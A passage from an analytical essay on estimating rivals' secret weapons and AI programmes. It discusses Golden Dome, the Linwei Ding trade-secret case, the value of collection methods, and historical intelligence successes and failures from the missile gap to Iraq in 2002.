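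More has become public since. In January 2026 a Pentagon official told Reuters that the foundations of the architecture were in place but its specifics were classified (*Trump's Golden Dome missile shield marks one year with little progress*). By April officials had finished an initial blueprint and described the main parts, which are satellites that track missiles worldwide, several kinds of interceptor, and a command system that links them (Edwards, 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). In November the programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had passed multiple tests "with flying colors", though DefenseScoop notes that details of the tests have been hard to obtain.

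An outsider now knows the programme's stated purpose, its broad layers and its planned dates, but still knows little about the number and placement of interceptors, how the parts share information or how well they work. Some of the classified equipment may not be purely defensive. One industry executive told Reuters that the equipment under debate could include anti-satellite weapons, but another thought it more likely concerned communications standards, so a foreign analyst should treat the anti-satellite role as a hypothesis.

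Even Americans are uncertain about the programme's scale. General Michael Guetlein, its director, puts the cost at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, puts it at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The two figures may not describe the same system. Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome* reports that, as of August 2026, Guetlein's office had declined the CBO's repeated requests for a briefing, while Guetlein complained that outside estimates had little to do with what his office was building. That may have changed since, but a foreign intelligence service relying on public estimates would have been just as uncertain.

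The secrecy has caused problems with Congress. Appropriators reported that they could not properly assess Golden Dome's resources for fiscal 2026, and demanded a spending plan, the system architecture and quarterly updates, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds*. Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, reports that the Pentagon forbade officials to discuss the programme in 2025, and that by August 2026 its director, Guetlein, was appealing for help. Secrecy is probably not the main cause of his trouble, which he blamed on the Pentagon's seeking the money mostly through one-off spending bills instead of the regular budget. Still, officials who need Congress to vote for a programme for a decade have a reason to reveal information about it that is unrelated to deterring a rival.

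### Espionage against AI developers

Private companies hold most of the secrets in advanced AI. The best-documented theft shows how hard it can be to link a stolen file to a foreign state.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and over about a year he took more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models. While still at Google he discussed a job with one Chinese company and founded another, Zhisuan, which told potential backers that it could replicate Google's computing platform.

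In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, between May 2022 and April 2023, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later in 2023, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day.

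The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of the sanctioned companies, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. The sanctions reflect the American government's view and don't settle what the court left open. For now, the case proves that an insider stole valuable AI secrets for a business in China, but not that the Chinese state directed him or that he meant to help it. The economic espionage conviction that Feith cites as a warning in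 *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, no longer stands.

Officials and former officials describe a much larger threat. At a hearing of the same committee in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said a Chinese intelligence officer today would be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) adds that stolen research can help a rival close a gap without paying for the work. Feith lists three threats: hacking, disloyal insiders and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. In September, American agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

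These warnings make it reasonable to believe that state spying on AI developers is common. China has a strong motive, and American officials have several times assessed that it stole data on military aircraft. The lack of matching convictions is weak evidence against the warnings, because nobody prosecutes a theft they haven't noticed, and agencies often keep quiet about the thefts they do notice. But many of the witnesses want more money or authority for counterintelligence, and their public statements don't show how often states succeed or how much they have obtained.

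*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI developers have been hiring from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves. It quotes the chief executive of Strider, a firm that researches state espionage, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Better security protects the models, but it also makes it harder for foreign services to judge what the developers have, so a good inside source becomes more valuable. Heavy-handed security also has drawbacks. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that at another hearing in June, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Others at the hearing argued that broad suspicion of researchers of Chinese descent undermines American security.

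The value-of-information calculation understates the appeal of these targets because it includes only what a government saves by choosing a better countermeasure. A thief can also use a stolen chip design or a copy of a model directly, and much of the alarm about AI espionage concerns this kind of copying. An intelligence service that only wants to know how far ahead a developer is could make do with much less, perhaps a few test results and the number of chips in use.

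### The case against heavy targeting

The most obvious objection is that collecting more on one target leaves fewer resources for others. H. R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, told the July hearing that the focus on counterterrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. Terrorism was a real danger, so the agencies weren't wrong to pursue it, but they missed knowledge they later needed. An all-out effort against China's AI could likewise draw resources away from work on missiles or pandemics, and nobody would see the loss for years.

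Each additional source also adds less. In the two-design example, the first source with a 30% chance of success is worth 5.4. A second, independent source matters only if the first fails, so it adds 0.7 × 5.4, or about 3.8. A third adds about 2.6. If each costs 3, the government should pay for only two. Real sources are rarely independent, which makes the drop steeper. Two satellites that photograph the same roof will both miss what is under it, so the second may add almost nothing.

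Heavy spying can also alarm the target. A rival that discovers the spying may see it as preparation for a preventive strike and speed up the programme.

The last problem is that effort tends to go where collection is easy. Judging teams by how many reports they produce encourages this, since a large construction site supplies material more reliably than a closed design office. Photographs of an AI data centre can help estimate how much computing power a rival has, but they reveal very little about what its unreleased models can do. If the government's decision depends on their abilities, a 10% chance of obtaining internal test results may be worth a lot, whereas another photograph may be worth nothing even if a source is 90% likely to produce it.

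Easy collection is sometimes the right choice, though, because it is cheap. Reading contract notices might have only a 10% chance of revealing the design and prospects of the weapon in the example, which would make it worth 1.8. If it cost 0.5, the government would gain 1.3. The agent with a 30% chance is worth 5.4, but if recruiting and protecting him cost 5, the government would gain only 0.4.

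## Choosing collection methods when the design is unknown

A manager who can afford both the contract notices and the agent should read the notices first, at a cost of 0.5, and pay 5 for the agent only if the notices don't give an answer. The average cost is then 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Starting with the agent costs an average of 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 5.35 for the same 37% chance of an answer. If the sources are independent and collection stops at the first answer, the cheapest order starts with the source that has the highest chance of success per unit of cost. A deadline can require a different order, because a service may have to start recruiting an agent before it has results from the cheaper sources.

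Real sources also help each other, since one can show where to point the next. When nobody knows the design, collectors can make use of this in five steps:

1. List the designs that physics and the rival's industry allow, plus "none of these".
2. Work out what signatures each design would leave during construction, testing and use.
3. Pick the observations that would best separate the designs.
4. Task the cheapest sensor that could make one of those observations.
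5. Use the result to drop or demote designs and to direct the next sensor.

### From possible designs to signatures

An annex to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) explains how American analysts worked out what to look for when searching for the launch sites of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The analysts knew from test flights that the missile was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas and needed guidance equipment on the ground. Each missile also needed enough propellant storage to fill at least five large rail tank cars. Probably only a railway could carry the missile any distance, so launch sites would need rail spurs.

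The missile's range narrowed the search further. The first version flew about 5,000 nautical miles and could cover most of the United States only from the Soviet north-west or Far East. A version with a lighter nosecone flew 7,000 nautical miles and could reach American targets from almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. For this version, analysts looked for sparsely populated places with a railway and a moderate climate, well away from the border, which still left a region stretching from Moscow to Lake Baikal. They examined about 100 specific areas and concluded that most of them probably held no ICBMs. They could not confirm or finally rule out the remaining dozen or so.

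The annex gives three hypotheses about how the Soviets were deploying the missile, all based on the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Launch Area A had a massive pad that trains supplied directly. Area C had a pair of simpler pads, which missiles probably reached by road.

| Hypothesis | What it implied outside the test range |
|---|---|
| Engineers perfected the missile first and the launch site afterwards | Simple pads like Area C, with few or none in use before 1961 |
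| They developed the missile and a rail-served site together | Massive pads like Area A, in use from early 1960 |
| They deployed a small early force, then a larger one | A few massive pads, followed by many simple ones |

The best way to distinguish the three hypotheses was to see what kind of pad the Soviets were building elsewhere and when they had started. More test flights would have helped much less, since all three were consistent with the flights so far.

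A Soviet secrecy measure gave analysts another signature to look for. Missile personnel used a special system of addresses for their personal telegrams, apparently to hide where they were serving. Once American intelligence recognised the system, each new address was a sign of a possible missile base. Analysts found only a few that might belong to ICBM sites, which suggested that deployment was not going very fast.

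### What each discipline can settle

| Discipline | Good for | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery | Location, size and progress of construction | Roofs, tunnels and cloud hide things; purpose is often unclear |
| Human sources | Purpose, plans and what happens indoors | Recruitment is slow; agents may lie or know only a small part |
| Intercepts | Orders, test data and who deals with whom | Encryption, couriers and staged conversations |
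| Physical measurement | Confirming that a reactor or engine has run | There may be nothing to measure before it runs |
| Open sources | Purchases, companies and people | Front companies, censorship and planted stories |

Human sources vary more in reliability than the other collection methods. Defectors exposed the weapons work inside Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian Soviet organisation, but another defector misled American analysts about Iraq with invented claims.

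Direct observation can also mislead about how many weapons a rival has, even when it is good evidence that they exist. At a Soviet air display in 1955, apparently the same ten bombers flew past the stand repeatedly in different formations, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, which implied a fleet of up to 40 after the usual allowance for aircraft under repair. The overestimates of bomber production that followed became known as the "bomber gap".

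### The missile gap

Fear of a "missile gap" came next. In August 1960 the American agencies could not positively identify any operational Soviet ICBM site. Their estimate that month, in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, relied heavily on Soviet strategy and manufacturing habits. It outlined three possible programmes that would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy favoured the lowest figure, the director of the CIA the middle one and the Air Force the highest.

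| Date of estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Dissenting views | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | Army and Navy 50; Air Force 200 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | Army and Navy "a few"; State Department 75–125; Air Force at least 120 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Air Force about 50 | 75–125 |

The 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), written that May. By then the agency had cut its own estimate to 50–100 launchers, though it still had no confirmed launch site beyond the test range. In June, the CIA explained that the figure depended mainly on a sense of the programme's tempo and a judgement about how much the agencies had missed. Such thin evidence could support estimates ranging from "a few" launchers to more than 120.

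The Army had complained in 1960 that its colleagues were ignoring negative evidence. How much a failed search proves depends on how much ground it covered. If a country has n sites, and searchers have an independent chance c of spotting each one, then

P(finding none) = (1 − c)ⁿ

The June estimate implied 10 to 15 launch complexes. If there were ten and searchers had a 10% chance of spotting each one, they would miss all ten about 35% of the time. If the chance were 50%, they would miss all ten only about once in a thousand searches. In June, large parts of the country had still not been searched, and the analysts admitted that they could not tell a small force from a well-hidden one.

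Coverage improved over the summer, chiefly because of Corona, the first American photographic reconnaissance satellite, although censors have removed the source from the published September estimate. According to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), analysts now had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. In three months they had positively identified three complexes under construction, all with pads like those at Area C, and had found a possible fourth. A fifth candidate, Plesetsk, had housing for at least 5,000 people, but analysts could not confirm any launchers there. The earlier search had done fairly well, because three of the five places had already been under suspicion.

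Analysts needed more than the photographs to explain why there were so few sites. Between January and mid-September the Soviets had launched new types of vehicle 26 times from Tyuratam, and a clandestine source had learned that the leadership wanted a less bulky missile. Analysts concluded that the Soviets had designed Area C for a smaller missile that was not ready yet, and had chosen to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model. Under all the June hypotheses, there would be a sizeable build-up of the existing missile. On 6 September Cabell, then acting director of the CIA, acknowledged the mistaken assumption in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* and warned that 50–100 was probably too high.

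Before the photographs did, another clandestine report had correctly cast doubt on high estimates of the Soviet ICBM force. According to a footnote to the June annex, senior Soviet officers said that talk of "hundreds" of ICBMs was "idle talk" at present. The source had a good record, but a few officers' remarks could hardly have settled an argument between the Air Force and the Army.

Counting launch pads made the forecasts easier to check. The best-observed complex had eight launchers, although analysts had thought four or six more likely. The high forecast for mid-1963 assumed 25 existing launchers and 12 new complexes of eight, for a total of 121. The low forecast assumed 10 existing launchers and eight new complexes, for a total of 74. Factory capacity would have been a much worse guide, since the June annex had calculated that one large plant could have supplied the force with 125 to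 200 missiles by mid-1961.

But analysts could not tell from the pads what Soviet leaders would order next. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of the estimates, acknowledges that forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

### Al Kibar

In Syria, American intelligence agencies used reports about people to find a region, satellite images to find a building there, and photographs from inside to identify the building. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes the sequence. From 2001 the agencies had information about dealings between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they thought the dealings were probably nuclear but did not know where the work was. In 2005 they had indications of a project in the Dayr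 az Zawr region, and they searched satellite images and found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates.

The Syrian building's purpose was hard to identify from above. It lacked the large electricity supply, ventilation and cooling equipment that analysts would expect at a reactor. Syria had also added thin walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Crail's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency examined satellite images of the site in October 2007, with inconclusive results.

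In spring 2007 the United States acquired dozens of photographs taken on the ground, inside and outside the building. Officials would not say who took them. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to satellite images. In one case they linked a crawlspace inside to a duct that came out of a window visible from above. The interior pictures showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes for fuel and control rods, much like those at Yongbyon.

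The analysts also tested innocent explanations. The building had no power lines for sending out electricity, and the site had no turbines or fuel storage for an oil-fired power station and no pipes for irrigation. Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The analysts considered whether North Korea was building the reactor for its own use, but decided it was for Syria. Israel destroyed the reactor in September 2007, before the Syrians had loaded any fuel, so it never produced the radioactive emissions that would have been the most direct signature of a working reactor.

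The officials had given the President four judgements with different confidence levels. A confidence level expresses how well the evidence supports a judgement rather than how probable the judgement is.

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Interior photographs that matched satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts |
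| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, later higher | Similar design, visits, a cargo transfer and events after the strike |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other sensible use, but no weapons work detected |

The officials believed the last judgement but had little direct evidence for it. A weapons programme also needs fuel for the reactor, a plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and a bomb design. The officials had found no separation plant in the area and had identified no source of fuel. One official agreed with a reporter that the reactor made no sense without a separation plant. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, which is compatible with the analysts' view but omits how little direct evidence supported it.

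Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad called it a military site. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor, which supports the strongest American judgement. The weakest judgement was still useful because it gave collectors reason to look next for a separation plant, a fuel supply and weapons designers.

### Chinese silos in commercial images

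In 2021, researchers outside government found Chinese missile silos that must have been very expensive to build. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies at the Middlebury Institute identified about 119 under construction near Yumen, in Gansu province. In July the Federation of American Scientists announced a field of about 110 near Hami, in Xinjiang. In August Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, appeared to have found a third field in Inner Mongolia. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese* reports that he used images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite whose pictures anyone can download free.

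Much of the Hami figure was a projection. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* reports domed shelters over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for another 19, and infers the rest from the site's grid-like layout. Identical domes linked Yumen and Hami to the missile training area at Jilantai. The Federation's *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* cautions that this does not prove the same construction was going on under every dome. A commercial radar satellite image of one dome at Yumen showed little more than the outlines of structures inside.

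The bigger uncertainty was what the silos would hold. Graphic News' *China building new nuclear missile base* (2021) reports that China had operated about 20 silos for its older DF-5 missile, and that the fields at Yumen and Hami would add some 250, which might hold the newer DF-41 with multiple warheads. If each of the 250 held a missile with three warheads, the total would be 750 warheads, more than twice the 350 that analysts then attributed to China. If only one silo in ten held a missile, with a single warhead each, the total would be 25. The silos would look the same in either case. WTOP's *China appears to be expanding its nuclear capabilities, new report says* (2021) discusses the possibility of a "shell game", in which a state deliberately builds more silos than it has missiles and moves the missiles between them, forcing an attacker to aim at every silo.

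Hans Kristensen, one of the researchers who found the Hami field, noted that it lay beyond the reach of conventional cruise missiles on American warships. China may have chosen the location to protect the missiles, but that would not explain why it wanted so many silos. To narrow the estimated number of missiles, an analyst would need evidence on missile production, warhead material and loading operations. Better pictures of the domes could supply only part of that evidence.

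### Human sources or better sensors

In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human sources more important. He is a RAND researcher and a former CIA case officer, an officer who recruits and runs agents. He expects AI to make good technical collection cheap for everyone, so that the advantage will come from what only people can provide. He compares this to betting on horses, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s, but instinct became valuable again once every serious bettor had a model.

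The comparison works better for competition between intelligence services than for estimating a secret programme. A cheap satellite image helps a government count China's missiles just as well if China has the same satellites. But analysts may be able to answer only the easy questions with sensors, and still need someone inside the programme for the rest. At Al Kibar, satellite images made the interior photographs more valuable because analysts could match the photographs to a building.

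Mulligan's argument about disinformation is stronger. Suppose a country's security service adds ten convincing fakes for every revealing phone call its officials make. An intercepted call then has a one in eleven chance of being real. An agent who knows which calls were real could make the intercepts useful again, even without knowing what anyone said. But the country's own officials would also need a way to tell the calls apart, and a foreign service could try to steal that instead.

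He adds that AI may weaken encryption and make electronic messages less trustworthy, which would bring back dead drops and brief in-person meetings. This argument is mostly about how a service should communicate with its agents, and less about whether it should recruit more of them.

AI also makes agents harder to run and their reports harder to trust. Mulligan himself describes drones that could follow every suspected case officer, and software that could flag a passer-by as a possible contact. Agents can also use language models to invent plausible reports. Mulligan suggests using AI to vet agents, and cites a system that separated liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field. Even if the system misjudged only 2% of liars and 2% of honest agents, and one agent in twenty were lying, about 28% of the agents it flagged as liars would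 be honest.

CSIS's 2020 brief *The Collection Edge* describes how software could plan satellite tasking, search wide areas for known signatures and use one sensor's detection to direct another, which specialists call "tip and cue". This would greatly speed up the last two steps of the procedure and help analysts, who already had more data than they could process. But rivals can learn to fool image-recognition software, and a system trained on familiar signatures may miss an unfamiliar design. In 1961, analysts recognised the pads at the new complexes because they had already seen Area C.

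Human sources could therefore become more valuable but less worth recruiting. The agent in the earlier example was worth 5.4 and cost 5. If fakes raised his value by a third, to 7.2, while surveillance doubled his cost to 10, the service should not recruit him. Mulligan accepts that the total supply of human intelligence may fall even as each additional piece becomes more valuable. The case for agents is strongest where sensors have least to observe, such as a government's intentions or the contents of a computer not connected to any network.

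Satellites can photograph a rival's AI data centres but not the test results of its unreleased models, so agents can help there too. Mulligan doubts that most case officers would recognise useful information about AI if they heard it, and wants all of them to have basic training in the subject. He also thinks they may need a different pitch for AI researchers. Some would dismiss an appeal to help the West beat China, but might talk to someone who shared their fear of what they were building.

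## Testing an estimate against the ways earlier ones failed

An intelligence service can ignore an excellent source. In the winter of 1946–47 a chemical engineer reported that a works at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. Further reports put the shipments at 30 tons a month, when the United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, where it helps to extract uranium metal from ore, and this much could yield up to 60 tons of uranium a month. CIA analysts saw that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but then decided that the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to run them (Steury 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*).

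### The date of the first Soviet bomb

The analysts took their uranium figures from pre-war geological surveys, which missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946. Those figures strongly influenced when Washington expected a Soviet bomb. In July 1949 a committee of American agencies gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. The Soviets tested their bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, although an Air Force plane had already collected radioactive debris from the explosion (Burr 2009).

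The first estimate, in October 1946, had given only a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Over the next two years analysts moved towards the later date. A memorandum to President Truman in July 1948, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, stated that the project's exact status was impossible to determine, but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. That date depended on assumptions that the available evidence already called into question.

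| Assumption | What should have prompted a second look |
|---|---|
| Pre-war surveys showed how much uranium the Soviets had | The Bitterfeld calcium; a report that a German mining expert was prospecting near Tashkent |
| The Soviets would need about as long as the Americans had | They knew that a bomb could work, could read the official American account of the project, and employed German specialists |
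| Spying had not helped them | A Soviet cipher clerk who defected in Canada in 1945 had exposed atomic espionage |

The analysts reasoned that a shortage of ore cancelled out any gain from German scientists or spies, so the rest of the estimate depended on one doubtful number, the ore supply. They might have caught this if they had listed their assumptions and written beside each one what they would expect to see if it were false. For the ore shortage, an obvious entry would have been large purchases of uranium-processing materials. Such a list would probably have moved the estimate towards 1950, though hardly as far as August 1949.

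The committee did better on the choice of reactor. The kind of reactor in question needs heavy water or very pure graphite to slow its neutrons. A State Department note attached to the July estimate reports definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but not even low-grade rumours of suitable graphite. Using heavy water alone, the Soviets could not have made enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. But the committee did not rule out a graphite reactor, and it had signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium, so it kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. The Soviets had in fact chosen graphite, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains.

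That October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. He was measuring from the earliest possible date, as the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) did a week later. Measured from the most probable date, the error was almost four years. Fay (2014), in a history thesis, objects that intelligence estimates are not meant to predict. That is true of the earliest date, which served military planners who wanted to be safe, but a "most probable" date is a prediction in the ordinary sense. If the estimate had given a probability for each year, Hillenkoetter could not have chosen the more favourable date afterwards.

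### Biopreparat and the limits of the view from outside

Recognising what Biopreparat was posed a bigger problem than timing. The Soviet Union created this network of institutes in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officially, its staff developed vaccines and other medical products. Both that work and growing anthrax for a bomb require fermenters, animal houses and sealed laboratories.

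American analysts suspected that the Soviets were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, but the anthrax came from a military laboratory. That laboratory was not part of Biopreparat, the Soviets' nominally civilian bioweapons network, so even a correct explanation of the outbreak would not have exposed the network. Western governments grasped its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, formerly Biopreparat's second-in-command, reached the United States in 1992 and said it had employed tens of thousands of people.

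Satellites had photographed many of the buildings, but a photograph of a fermentation plant is weak evidence either way if a vaccine factory would look the same. Analysts can check for this problem by asking, before they task the satellite, how the picture would differ if the site had a legitimate purpose. If they can't name a difference, they need someone who has worked inside.

Analysts should assess each of a defector's claims separately, because a defector can be right about the existence of a programme and unreliable about its achievements. Pasechnik named institutes that outsiders could later visit. When British and American teams went to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, but the teams could compare what they saw with his account. Some of Alibek's more dramatic claims, such as work on a hybrid of smallpox and Ebola, have never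 been confirmed.

### How the surprise of 1991 shaped the error of 2002

In November 1990 American analysts had detected no formal, coordinated nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and concluded that the country probably would not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Iraq had come much closer to a bomb than almost anyone expected. Before the war the analysts also thought that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to 30,165 litres.

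The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, published in 2005 by a panel President George W. Bush had appointed, describes how these discoveries affected later estimates. Analysts had once concluded that a hidden programme did not exist, and they did not want to repeat the mistake. Iraq concealed much of its past work until Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in 1995, and in 1998 American tests found traces of VX nerve agent on an old warhead. Both revelations concerned weapons made before 1991, but analysts treated them as signs that Iraq was still hiding something.

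US intelligence agencies were fairly careful in their assessments of Iraq for most of the 1990s. Carnegie Endowment (2004) judges their nuclear assessments before 2002 broadly accurate, though it thinks they overestimated chemical and biological weapons even then. In December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards rebuilding the nuclear programme, but their October 2002 estimate went much further.

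| Judgement in October 2002 | Main support | What investigators found after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme (moderate confidence) | Orders for high-strength aluminium tubes | The tubes were best explained by rockets; the programme had ended in 1991 |
| Iraq had biological weapons (high confidence) | One Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball | He had invented his story; Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 |
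| Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held 100 to 500 tons | Satellite pictures of tanker trucks | No credible sign of production after 1991; the trucks were probably doing routine work |

Analysts judged that a type of tanker truck seen at certain depots indicated chemical weapons, that the heavy traffic meant the army already had the weapons, and that Iraq must therefore have resumed production. Even if each step was 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three were right was only about 51%.

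The traffic may not have increased. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and in March 2002 it began regularly photographing depots it had rarely covered before. Analysts did not know how much the coverage had changed. For example, if they had seen trucks in 10 of 50 pictures one year and 24 of 120 the next, the sightings would have more than doubled, but the rate would have been 20% both times. Dividing the sightings by the number of pictures would have revealed the problem.

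The worst mistake was to count missing or contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons left, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. Nuclear analysts told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. In 1990 analysts had taken a lack of evidence to mean that no coordinated programme existed, but by 2002 they treated it as proof of how well Iraq could hide one.

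The suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had deceived inspectors and only a handful of people around Saddam Hussein knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons. One source said that in the Middle East it would be suicide for Iraq to admit having no such weapons, which is much the same fear of local enemies that Treverton suggests. A 2006 CIA review faulted analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism", according to the National Security Archive (2012), which obtained the document.

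The commission found no evidence that political pressure had altered the judgements. However, the Energy Department had endorsed the wider nuclear judgement even though it rightly doubted the nuclear explanation for the tubes. One of its analysts told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say the opposite. That looks like a form of pressure, even if nobody gave an order. The commission also had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence.

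### Checks for the next estimate

The argument about the tubes lends itself to a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the former CIA analyst Richards Heuer popularised. Analysts list the possible explanations, set each piece of evidence against all of them, and look for what would be surprising under one but not another. They then favour the explanation that the evidence contradicts least, instead of the one with the most items in its favour. With the evidence that the commission collected, the exercise might look like this:

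| Evidence | If Iraq wanted rockets | If Iraq wanted centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Same material and dimensions as tubes that Iraq had declared for its 81 mm rockets in 1996 | Expected | A remarkable coincidence |
| High-strength alloy | Expected; at least 14 countries had used it in rockets | Also usable |
| Very tight manufacturing limits | Odd, though inexperienced engineers often ask for too much | Also odd; they were looser than for Iraq's earlier centrifuges |
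| Enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges | Plausible | Odd; no country secretly seeking a bomb had ever run so many |
| Iraq said that they were for rockets | Expected | Expected, as a cover story |

The evidence in the first row does the most to distinguish between the two explanations. The last row should count for almost nothing, since Iraq would have said the same thing in either case. But the table is useful only if someone has found the facts to put in it. The Army's rocket specialists, whose opinion strengthened the CIA's confidence, did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket, although the Energy Department had published them within the government a year earlier.

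Analysts also need to count sources rather than reports. American intelligence circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball, all of which came through a foreign service that refused the Americans direct access to him. If analysts start at even odds, and each report is three times as likely when the programme exists as when it doesn't, three independent reports raise the odds to 27:1, or about 96%. Three from the same man might leave them near 3:1, or 75%, because his later reports mostly repeat whatever was right or wrong in the first. The error also spread to the judgment on chemical weapons. A CIA analyst told the commission that much of the confidence in that judgment had come from the confidence about biological weapons.

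Analysts looking for deception should set out what the rival would want outsiders to believe, which channels it could use to mislead them, and what traces a deception would leave. Listing the traces keeps the suspicion testable, since a hidden factory still needs power and staff, and a planted informant should get some details wrong. Finding nothing can be weak evidence against a suspected secret programme, as the earlier arithmetic on missed missile sites showed, but can't be evidence that the programme exists.

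Analysts should state probability and confidence separately. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysts, gives phrases such as "likely" (55–80%) numerical meanings and instructs analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. It also requires them to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives. In 2002, analysts could have written that Iraq was probably rebuilding its nuclear programme, and then that their confidence was low because one disputed purchase supported most of the case. The President would then have known how weak the evidence was when he decided whether to go to war.

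Finally, analysts can write down beforehand what would change their minds. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested finding the specifications of the Italian rocket from which Iraq had copied its own. The agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. If the estimate had said in advance that a match with the rocket would overturn the judgement, the refusal would have been much harder to defend. The condition must also be something analysts could realistically see happen. It was unrealistic to wait for a confidant of Saddam to come forward.

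### Team B

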